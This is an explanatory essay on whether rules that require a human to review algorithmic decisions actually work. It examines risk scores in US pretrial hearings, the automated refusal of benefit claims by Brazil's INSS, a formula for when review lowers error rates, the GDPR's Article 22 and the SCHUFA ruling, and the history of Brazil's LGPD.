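# Human oversight of government algorithms: whether review rules such as the GDPR and Brazil's LGPD make it effective

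## What human oversight of government algorithms is meant to do

Many laws require human oversight as a safeguard when a public body uses an algorithm to help decide a person's case, so that an official can check the result. A government algorithm is any computer procedure that makes or informs such a decision, whether it follows a short list of fixed rules or uses machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past cases. Human oversight means a person's judgement on one particular output, before or after it takes effect. The reviewer is the official whose job is to give that judgement.

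The best-known rules requiring human oversight are in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions made without human involvement, and Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lets people ask for a review of an automated decision afterwards. Policies that rely on a reviewer assume that an official who looks at an algorithm's output will remove more mistakes than they add. Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that lawmakers had never examined this assumption and that most of the evidence contradicts it. Green proposed that agencies justify both an algorithm and the human oversight planned for it before adopting either.

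### A risk score and a benefit system

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused goes home or waits for trial in jail. Many courts give the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for violence. *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), lists the nine factors used to calculate the score, which cover age, the current charge, criminal record and past attendance at court.

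The arithmetic can be done on paper. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out a points table for missed court dates, in which a charge already pending at the time of arrest adds one point and any earlier conviction adds one. A single missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and an older missed hearing adds one. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed hearing therefore has four points, which the table converts into a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A local policy then matches scores to conditions of release. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, judges typically also have information about the alleged offence, the strength of the evidence and the person's family and work, and they always make the final decision. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the score statewide, and courts across the country run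 hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

At Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS), people can claim a pension or maternity pay through an online portal. Software compares their answers and attachments with government records, matches the claim to a scenario staff have set up in advance, and then grants it, refuses it or asks for more documents. A second tool uses machine learning to group pending claims by similarity and pick out those the software can handle automatically. An internal INSS audit, *Automação da Análise dos Requerimentos de Benefícios* (2026), found that the software concluded 543,419 claims for six kinds of benefit in the first half of 2025, refusing 280,231 and granting 263,188. The INSS aimed to decide 55% of all completed benefit claims this way by the end of 2025.

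The PSA is an advisory algorithm, which gives a score to an official who formally decides. An INSS refusal of this kind is a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement. The difference determines when a person could review the case. A judge is involved before anything happens to the defendant and can depart from what the score suggests, which is called an override. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom and found that overrides were common. A Brazilian claimant, by contrast, is refused without any official having looked at the claim. A person reviews it only if the software passes the case to staff, or if the claimant complains and the institute assigns someone to look again.

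Systems do not always pass cases to staff when they should. Under the INSS's own rules, when the software cannot confirm a period of farm work that a claimant has declared, an official must check it by hand. The program did not include this step, and the auditors found that it had been refusing such claims outright. One claimant had declared farm work from January 2005 to June 2025, but the software confirmed only the years from 2010 to 2021. Adding the unconfirmed earlier years would have brought the total to more than sixteen years, enough for the old-age pension. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among common false assumptions about oversight. It gives a welfare example similar to the Brazilian case, in which a system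 that finds a conflict between income records and a claimant's declaration should alert an official, but will do so only if someone designed it to.

Calling a system advisory can also be misleading. The EDPS argues that if an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, no matter who signs the decision.

### Why agencies want both rules and discretion

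Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers all apply general policies to particular people. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, and Green uses his account of their dilemma to explain why oversight policies exist. These officials must treat everyone equally, which requires rules with clear definitions and fixed consequences, but they must also respond to individual circumstances, which requires discretion. More of one generally means less of the other, and no formula determines the right balance.

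Under a fixed points table, a defendant who skipped a hearing to avoid trial gets the same two points as one who missed it because of a sick child. A judge who hears the second defendant's explanation can discount the missed date. But another judge might hear the same explanation and not discount it, in which case the outcome depends on which judge hears the case.

Agencies have good reasons to want less discretion. It makes people's liberty and income depend on the morals and moods of unelected officials, and it leaves room for prejudice. Algorithms apply the same rule every time and cost less per case. Green also accepts evidence that they can make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants do. But officials still need some discretion, because public policies have vague and conflicting goals that somebody has to reconcile case by case, and rule writers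 can't foresee every situation. Many people also believe that a decision about them should take account of their circumstances, whether or not that leads to a better result. In practice, government algorithms in criminal justice, policing, education and welfare have had high error rates, and many have been biased against women, minorities or people on low incomes.

Human review is meant to combine an algorithm's consistency with a person's ability to make exceptions and catch mistakes. APPR, for example, offers "more effective and consistent pretrial decisions" and adds on the same page that the PSA score "does not replace judicial discretion".

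The promises of consistency and discretion conflict. A judge who never departs from the score exercises no discretion in practice, and every departure reduces consistency. Green criticises oversight policies for demanding both without acknowledging the conflict, which leaves reviewers with guidance they cannot satisfy. That seems right about the policies, but it does not prove that the two cannot be combined. Reviewers who intervened rarely, and only when the algorithm had plainly missed something, would correct some bad decisions with little loss of consistency. The EDPS doubts that real officials behave this way. It quotes a warning from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that a hybrid of human and algorithm can produce "the worst of both worlds", with human bias undoing the algorithm's consistency while the algorithm's speed and rigidity leave little room for human judgement.

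### What the policies ask of a reviewer

Green assembled 41 policy documents to find out what governments expect from reviewers. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and followed up academic work and news reports on AI regulation. Green also searched for manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial American cases: risk scores in criminal justice, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in a Pennsylvania county choose which families to investigate. The set included any document that gave official direction on how people should use or oversee a public-sector algorithm. Green then read each document for its central principle, drawing the categories from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand. The sorting was fairly easy because the documents repeat one another's phrases.

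| Central demand | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Documents on the US risk tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Preserve human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Ensure "meaningful" human input | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The restrictions on solely automated decisions largely follow the GDPR. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default. Bahrain, Brazil, Québec and Uganda had laws or bills that permit them but give the people affected certain protections. The most common protection is a right to human intervention after the decision, which Green found stated explicitly in twelve of the policies. These rules apply only where no human took part in the decision, so they do not cover a judge who uses a risk score.

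Documents that stress discretion are aimed at that judge. They call for officials to be free to depart from the output. Canada's directive on automated decision-making, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision wherever a federal decision is likely to have a high impact. Allegheny County answered public concern about its screening tool by saying that supervisors keep "full discretion" over which calls to pursue. The company behind COMPAS, a score that predicts re-arrest, concedes that the score is sometimes wrong and tells agencies to encourage staff to override it where appropriate. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges decide how much weight to give them.

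The call for "meaningful" input responds to a loophole. If the law covers only decisions made without human involvement, an agency can avoid it by having someone sign each one. The UK's data protection regulator has therefore warned that a decision stays within the GDPR's restriction even if a human has "rubberstamped" it, and a Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of important decisions that involve facial recognition. None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Green could extract from them that reviewers need the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's output.

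Green gathered the documents by search and did not draw a sample, so "20 of 41" is not an estimate of how laws worldwide divide. The discretion row in particular is large because Green chose to include two American controversies; without the documents on the risk tools, it would have four entries. The counts are also dated, because the survey is from 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Lawmakers have continued to rely on human reviewers since then. The Act is now law, and its Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards cannot remove, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).

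### When review lowers the error rate

Green also complains that oversight policies lack a measure of success. Later work has moved towards one. The EDPS calls oversight effective when a person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that the most demanding form of oversight has to reduce the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those from the AI.

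A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the reviewer's task through signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. The theory counts both the signals an observer notices and the false alarms they raise, because someone who reports a tone every time will never miss one but has shown no skill.

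For a reviewer, the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that they correct is the catch rate, *c*. The share of its correct outputs that they replace with a wrong decision is the wrongful override rate, *w*. Let *e* be the algorithm's own error rate. After review, *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases are wrong because nobody caught the algorithm's mistake, and (1 − *e*)*w* are wrong because a reviewer spoiled a correct output. Together:

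**error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w***

Without review the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore helps only when

***e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w***

or, in words, when reviewers correct more errors than they create.

If an algorithm is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, reviewers who catch half of its errors but wrongly override 10% of its correct outputs will fix 50 errors and introduce 90. That leaves 140 wrong decisions, compared with 100 from the algorithm alone. To break even, the reviewers could wrongly override no more than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or about 5.6%.

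The trouble comes from the proportions. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so the catch rate has to be more than nine times the wrongful override rate before review does any good. A better algorithm makes this harder. Here are the same reviewers, with *c* at 50% and *w* at 10%, on 1,000 cases from algorithms of different quality:

| Algorithm's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Errors created | Wrong after review | Break-even *w* |
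|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 98 | 108 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 5.6% |
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 | 21.4% |

These reviewers improve on an algorithm only if it is wrong in more than one case in six. By this measure, human review is most likely to help when the algorithm is so poor that an agency might do better not to use it.

The catch rate alone is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose an official ignores the algorithm, decides each case independently, and is right 80% of the time whether or not the algorithm was right. This official catches 80 of the 100 errors but changes 180 of the 900 correct outputs to wrong ones, for 200 wrong decisions in all. The formula gives 20%, the official's own error rate. An official who signs everything unread provides no safeguard, but leaves the total at 100, half as many.

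A quicker test is available when a decision has only two possible outcomes. In that case, review lowers the error rate if and only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the main example, reviewers made 140 overrides and got 50 right, a little over a third. An agency could apply this test using only a sample of overrides, but it would learn nothing from that sample about the errors reviewers left uncorrected.

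An error rate of around 10% is plausible. The news agency Folhapress reported that Brazil's federal audit court found errors in 10.94% of the INSS's automatic refusals between January and May 2024, compared with 13.2% of the refusals that staff issued in 2023. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they leave out claims that the INSS wrongly granted, they come from different years, and staff get the harder cases. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that an official would have done better than the software.

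Some of the formula's simplifying assumptions matter a good deal. It treats every decision as right or wrong with two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, but a pension can also be granted in the wrong amount. A reviewer who replaces a wrong amount with one closer to the correct amount has helped the claimant, yet the formula still counts the decision as an error.

It also treats all errors as equally serious. Aroldo Cedraz, the audit court's rapporteur in the case, warned that a wrongful refusal can put the subsistence of applicants and their dependants at risk, since these benefits are income for basic needs (quoted in Correio da Manhã, 2025). Suppose that in the main example every override turned a refusal into a grant. Reviewers would then have corrected 50 wrongful refusals and made 90 payments that the law did not allow. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than 1.8 times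 as bad as a wrongful payment should welcome that review, even though it raised the number of errors. If every override instead turned a grant into a refusal, the same weighting would make the review look much worse than the error count does.

Reviewers' time costs money too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that a review is worth having only if it reduces the chance of error by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If 10% of outputs are wrong before review and 14% after, even a free review would not be worth having. If the reviewers cut their wrongful overrides to 2%, the error rate after review would be 6.8%, and a review could then cost up to 3.2% of the loss from an error. Where a wrong decision does 10,000 reais of damage, that is 320 reais.

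Not every case reaches a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs are reviewed, however competent the reviewers are. The relevant *e* is the error rate among the cases under review. If people who complain usually have good reason to, that rate may be far higher than 10%, and the reviewers from the example could reduce errors among complaints even though they would add errors if they reviewed every case. Research on how to select cases for review sometimes leaves out reviewers' mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes, as a deliberate simplification, that reviewers are always right. This sets *c* at 100% and *w* at zero, so more review is always better and only the budget limits it.

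The catch rate also depends on the system being reviewed. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on false matches from commercial face recognition systems. Even untrained reviewers removed a significant number of them, which is evidence in favour of review. Stricter security settings reduced the number of false matches, but those that remained were harder for people to spot, so *c* fell along with *e*. Reviewers' success also varied between algorithms of comparable accuracy. An agency therefore cannot measure its reviewers on one system and assume the same catch rate for another.

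The last assumption is that somebody knows the right answer. For a pension claim, an auditor who takes the time can usually work it out from the law. The right answer is much harder to know for pretrial release, because once a judge has jailed a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court. The formula also covers only whether a defendant comes back, while a judge may have other reasons for a decision. For example, a judge might accept that a defendant is high-risk but release them because their two children have no other carer.

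## When the GDPR requires a human in the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, in *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*, gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. It also sets out three exceptions and the safeguards that apply to them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives the final interpretation of EU law, held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, although it is called a right. An agency can therefore break it even if the person affected doesn't object. Under Brazil's LGPD, by contrast, people have to ask for a review.

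If an exception to the prohibition applies, an agency may let software decide alone, as long as a person is available afterwards to anyone who wants to contest the result.

### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 applies only when a decision about a person rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory notes printed before the articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. It adds that a decision "may include a measure". The CJEU concluded that the word is broad enough to cover many kinds of act, even calculating a probability about someone.

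This breadth matters for fraud detection, where software may pick out claimants for investigation without refusing them anything. Recital 71 lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions. This suggests singling someone out for scrutiny can count as a decision, at least when the consequences are serious.

The word "solely" causes most of the trouble. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained it under the country's former version of Article 22 as meaning a process that is "totally automated" (ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*). The processing may include profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, behaviour or performance at work. Simple software can make automated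 decisions too, for example by refusing everyone whose recorded income is above a fixed limit.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The Article 29 Working Party, then the group of European data protection regulators, gave the denial of child or housing benefit as an example in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. The rule also covers decisions with "similarly significant" effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Nobody has a legal right to a loan, but being refused one can still do a lot of damage.

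### The exception that public bodies use

An organisation may make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them. A welfare agency usually has no contract with a claimant, and consent is a weak basis because someone who needs the money can hardly refuse. Public bodies therefore depend on authorisation by law.

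Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It does not mention decisions that a law authorises. For those, the authorising law must itself contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and a parliament could have read this as permission to choose safeguards that involved no human.

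The CJEU rejected that reading in 2023, holding that a law authorising automated decisions must include at least the same three rights. The law must also oblige the agency to use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data, minimise the risk of errors, keep the data secure and prevent discrimination. A government also cannot use the exception to avoid the GDPR's general principles, such as the requirement that personal data be accurate.

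National laws varied considerably before the 2023 ruling. Green found that eight EU countries and the UK had specifically addressed automated decisions when they implemented the GDPR. France, Germany and the Netherlands set different requirements for particular public and private settings, while a Slovenian text called for impact assessments in advance. The Austrian, French and Slovenian texts did not explicitly include a right to human intervention. Since the ruling, a country can't authorise automated decisions under a law that omits this right.

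Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for sensitive information, including data on health, ethnic origin and religion. An agency may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards either way. A disability benefit system would have to meet this test because it could hardly work without health data.

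The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, rather than the GDPR, covers police forces, prosecutors and prisons when they deal with crime. Article 11 of the directive requires each EU country to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 has no exceptions for contracts or consent, but it otherwise resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and also applies only to decisions made "solely" by automated means.

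### How a signature can take a decision outside the rule

Green argues that this restriction leaves out most of the systems people worry about. When governments use algorithms, an official usually makes the final decision, particularly in criminal justice and child welfare.

Article 22 of the GDPR has a loophole for rubber-stamped decisions. An agency that openly automates its refusals needs a law that authorises this and provides safeguards. If it pays someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, it could argue that it needs neither. Green points out that Article 22 may therefore encourage agencies to add reviewers who do nothing useful.

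Some of the GDPR still applies to advisory algorithms. An organisation must assess the risks in advance when it evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The ICO's *What else do we need to consider if Article 22 applies?* notes that this duty holds even if the processing is not solely automated. But an impact assessment covers the system as a whole and does not give a claimant the right to have an official reconsider a particular refusal.

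The regulators had tried to close the loophole in 2018, when they wrote in their guidelines that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, a decision remains solely automated if an official routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result.

That is a sensible reading of Article 22, since the rule would otherwise protect almost nobody. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they set no minimum for how much work a reviewer has to do. An official who spends two minutes on each file and changes one recommendation in a hundred might be reviewing conscientiously or just approving whatever the algorithm recommends.

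### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU instead asked how much an algorithm's output had determined the result. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German company whose credit scores were in dispute. The company assigns a person to a group of people with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to do something, such as repay a loan.

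A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which factors it used or how much each counted. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to do business with. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

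The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is a decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, because a score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, noted that the only contested part of the test was whether the score counted as a decision. Nobody disputed that a loan refusal was serious enough or that a computer had produced the score.

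Its main reason was that people in OQ's position would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have a duty to explain, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling still allows scoring, but whoever produces a decisive score must fit one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law was sufficient, because it regulated the use of credit scores but not their production. Welfare legislation could have the same defect if it let officials consult a risk score but did not authorise anyone to calculate it.

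The SCHUFA judgment came out a year after Green's article and addresses part of its criticism. Having a human at the end of the process no longer guarantees that everything before it falls outside Article 22. But the rule still doesn't cover a score that officials weigh seriously against other evidence.

### Scores passed around within one agency

A tax authority might calculate a fraud-risk score and send it to a separate welfare agency, which stops payments to nearly everyone with a high score. This closely resembles SCHUFA, with public bodies in place of the credit agency and the bank. The outcome is less clear if the welfare agency's own data team produces the score and passes it to the benefits office.

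SCHUFA arguably doesn't cover the second situation. The question before the CJEU concerned a score sent to another "controller", the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. When the judges warned of a gap in protection, they referred specifically to the involvement of three parties. A single agency has all the information about both the score and the refusal, so it can't tell a claimant to ask someone else.

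However, much of the Court's reasoning would also apply inside an agency. It gave "decision" a broad meaning, looked at the score's actual influence, and relied on the purpose of Article 22, which is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing. Those risks remain when an agency produces the score itself. Limiting the ruling to outside suppliers would also let agencies easily avoid it by building their own scoring systems. It therefore seems more likely than not that a decisive internal score counts as a decision under Article 22, although SCHUFA alone does not settle this because the case was about private credit.

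The answer may make little practical difference. If the benefits office always follows the score, a claimant can instead rely on the 2018 guidelines and argue that the refusal itself was solely automated. If that argument succeeded, the same agency would owe the same safeguards.

Both arguments depend on evidence about what officials do, but how often they agree with the software is a poor guide to whether they review its recommendations. If software recommends refusing 1,000 claims and is wrong about 20 of them, a perfect reviewer would correct those 20 and agree with the software 98% of the time, while a reviewer who never opened a file would agree 100% of the time. Both follow the software "in almost all cases", the phrase that was so important in SCHUFA. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what the officials looked at, how long they spent on it, and whether they had the power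 to reach a different result.

### What an agency has to explain

Anyone subject to a solely automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA left open how much detail this requires. The CJEU addressed that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused someone a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found the person not creditworthy enough.

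The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their data into the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every computing step isn't enough. One way to provide it may be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For instance, a welfare agency could tell a claimant that the software would have granted the benefit if it had recorded a monthly income 200 euros lower.

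The Court also limited the use of trade secrecy, which SCHUFA had cited against OQ. A company that wants to protect its method must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then balances the company's interests against the person's. This matters for public bodies that buy software from private vendors.

Such an explanation can be more useful to a claimant than the right to human intervention, because it shows them what to dispute. But the GDPR guarantees it only for decisions under Article 22. If an agency successfully argues that a refusal falls outside the article because an official signed it, the claimant loses this right along with the others.

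### The UK's version since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026, replaced that article and ended its general prohibition. An organisation with a lawful basis for using someone's data may now usually make significant decisions about them by solely automated means if it offers safeguards. Restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

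According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), the safeguards in Article 22C include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. Article 22 provides much the same rights in the EU.

| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
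| Human involvement | "Solely" automated, with "meaningful" added by regulators | "Meaningful" appears in the law itself |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | Restrictions remain, with limited exceptions |
| Rights after the decision | Human intervention, giving one's view, contesting | The same, plus information about the decision |
| Advisory algorithm with meaningful review | Outside the rule unless its output is itself a decision | No Article 22C safeguards |

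(The EU's right to information is in other articles of the GDPR, which is why it does not appear in the first column.)

The UK has dealt with nominal reviewers more directly than the EU. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful. Agencies also have less reason to add a nominal reviewer, since they can now automate most decisions openly.

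The drawback of the UK rule is that a public body no longer needs a specific law authorising it to automate decisions. The EU rule requires a legislature to approve the practice and write safeguards into the law, whereas a UK agency can often rely on its existing legal powers, and a human may become involved only after a claimant complains.

Huq notes that the safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if an advisory AI system materially influenced the outcome. People affected by those decisions must rely on general public law, including officials' duty to make reasonable inquiries before deciding.

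### The European Commission's proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws. It wanted to state that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met". The same wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft for the national governments. The Commission presented the change as a clarification, but EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that it would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

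The objection has some merit even though the exceptions would stay. In SCHUFA, the CJEU derived the prohibition partly from the phrase "right not to be subject". Companies and agencies could cite new wording as evidence that lawmakers intended something weaker than a prohibition.

The governments' drafts then moved closer to the existing text. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of changes to Article 22's structure. In May, the explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again described a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It kept a narrower clarification that, for contracts, an organisation could call an automated decision "necessary" even if a human could have made it. That would help banks and insurers more than welfare agencies, which rely on authorisation by law.

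The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission can start once Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) reports that Parliament expects to do so in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form. The part of the Omnibus that took effect in July 2026 changed the AI Act, not the GDPR.

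### One refusal, with and without a signature

A woman in an EU country might apply for housing benefit after losing her job. Eligibility depends on current income, and hers is now well below the limit. She attaches her dismissal letter, but the agency's software checks last year's tax record, finds a salary above the limit and wrongly marks the claim for refusal.

In the first version, the agency sends the refusal automatically. Article 22 applies because this is a decision made without human involvement, and denying a statutory benefit has a legal effect. The agency therefore needs a law that authorises automated refusals and contains the required safeguards. Without one, the refusal breaches Article 22 even if the woman never complains. If such a law exists, the agency may refuse her before any official has looked at her claim, but she can then demand an explanation, point out the old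 tax record and have an official review the claim.

In the second version, the software sends the same result to an official, who signs it. The agency can say that a human made the decision, but whether that is legally true depends on what the official did before signing.

If the official approved a batch of 200 refusals without opening the files, the regulators' guidelines would still treat the decision as solely automated. The woman could also cite SCHUFA and argue that the software's recommendation was the real decision, because officials followed it in almost every case. Either argument would restore the protections from the first version. But she would have difficulty proving either one, because she has only a letter with a name at the bottom, and the agency holds the records of how long the official spent on her claim and how often staff reject the software's recommendations.

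Now suppose the official opened the file, read the dismissal letter, had full authority to grant the claim, and trusted the tax record anyway. That is probably meaningful involvement, so Article 22 no longer covers the refusal unless the recommendation itself counts as a decision. The woman has still been refused a benefit she is entitled to, despite the human review, though she keeps whatever appeal national law gives her against an official's mistake.

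## Brazil's LGPD and review on request

Under Brazil's LGPD, a public body can let software refuse claims without a special law. It may use personal data to carry out policies provided for in laws, regulations or agreements, and the LGPD does not prohibit fully automated decisions. The claimant's protection is a review after the decision, which the claimant must request.

### What Article 20 covers

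Article 20 of the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)* (2018), as consolidated by Brazil's lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, lets people request a review of any decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects their interests. These include decisions that define someone's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. Affecting someone's interests seems to be a lower threshold than the GDPR's requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect. A refusal by the social security institute, the INSS, clearly meets it because the claimant loses income.

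As in the GDPR, the word "solely" leaves a loophole for refusals that an official signs. The LGPD does not define how much the official must do before a decision stops counting as solely automated.

The article also entitles people, on request, to clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, but the organisation may withhold trade and industrial secrets. If it refuses on that ground, the data protection authority, the ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination. This remedy is narrow, because software that relies on last year's salary can wrongly refuse a benefit without discriminating, and Article 20 does not entitle the claimant to see the audit's findings.

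The LGPD does not apply when data is used only for public security, national defence, state security or criminal investigation, which it leaves to separate legislation. Someone whom the police stop because of a false face recognition match therefore cannot demand a review under Article 20, while someone whose pension the INSS refuses can.

Article 20 sets no deadline for a review. When a public body makes the decision, the LGPD leaves deadlines and procedures to other laws, particularly those on administrative procedure, access to information and access to one's own records.

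### How the human reviewer disappeared

Nazareno and Pinheiro (2019), legislative consultants to the lower house, explained in *Medida Provisória nº 869, de 2018* that the law Congress passed in 2018 originally guaranteed review by a "natural person", the legal term for a human being.

On 28 December 2018 the government published provisional measure 869. A provisional measure is a presidential decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it in time. The main purpose of this one was to create the ANPD, because an earlier veto had removed the articles establishing it. It also deleted the words "natural person" from Article 20, so people could still request a review, but the law no longer specified who would do it. Most of the LGPD was not due to take effect until 24 months after its publication in August 2018, so nobody had yet been able to use the right to review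 by a natural person.

Members of Congress proposed 176 amendments to the measure. Amendment 17, from the deputy Orlando Silva, sought to restore review by a person, and the bill that Congress passed in 2019 restored it in a new third paragraph of Article 20. A natural person would have to carry out the review, under ANPD regulations that took account of an organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing.

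President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph on 8 July 2019, with the support of the economy and science ministries, the comptroller general's office and the central bank. In *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), he argued that making every solely automated decision open to human review would wreck the business plans of many companies, "notably start-ups". He said it would also interfere with how banks assess credit risk, which would make loans scarcer or more expensive for consumers and even affect inflation and monetary policy.

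The reasoning has weak points. Only people who ask get a review, so a lender's costs would depend on the number of complaints, not the number of loans it decides. The paragraph also required the ANPD to consider an organisation's size, which let it be more lenient with start-ups. Bolsonaro could have replied that the ANPD would decide only how small firms organised human review, so they would still have to offer it, and a firm built to run without staff would have nobody to do it. This is a fair reading of the text, but it supports only an exemption for small firms.

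None of the reasons for vetoing human review concerned public bodies. Bolsonaro did mention social security in the message, but to defend a different veto. He argued that agencies had to keep sharing personal data because the INSS relies on records from other bodies to recognise people's benefits. Errors in those records are an obvious source of wrongful refusals, but he did not consider what would happen to a claimant who wanted a person to review a refusal. The veto on human review was justified by the needs of start-ups and banks, but it removed the human reviewer from the benefit system as well.

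Congress upheld the veto on 2 October 2019. Overturning it would have taken the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators. Eight days earlier, Congress had rejected five of the other eight vetoes to the same law, so it was not simply deferring to the president. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, wrote in *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) that the vote meant another machine could now do the review.

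### Green's reading of the Brazilian law

Green's survey implies that the LGPD contains an explicit right to human intervention, because it lists three European texts as lacking one but does not list Brazil's. The 2018 version of the LGPD did contain such a right, but the current law does not. An outdated text or translation might explain the error, though this is a guess.

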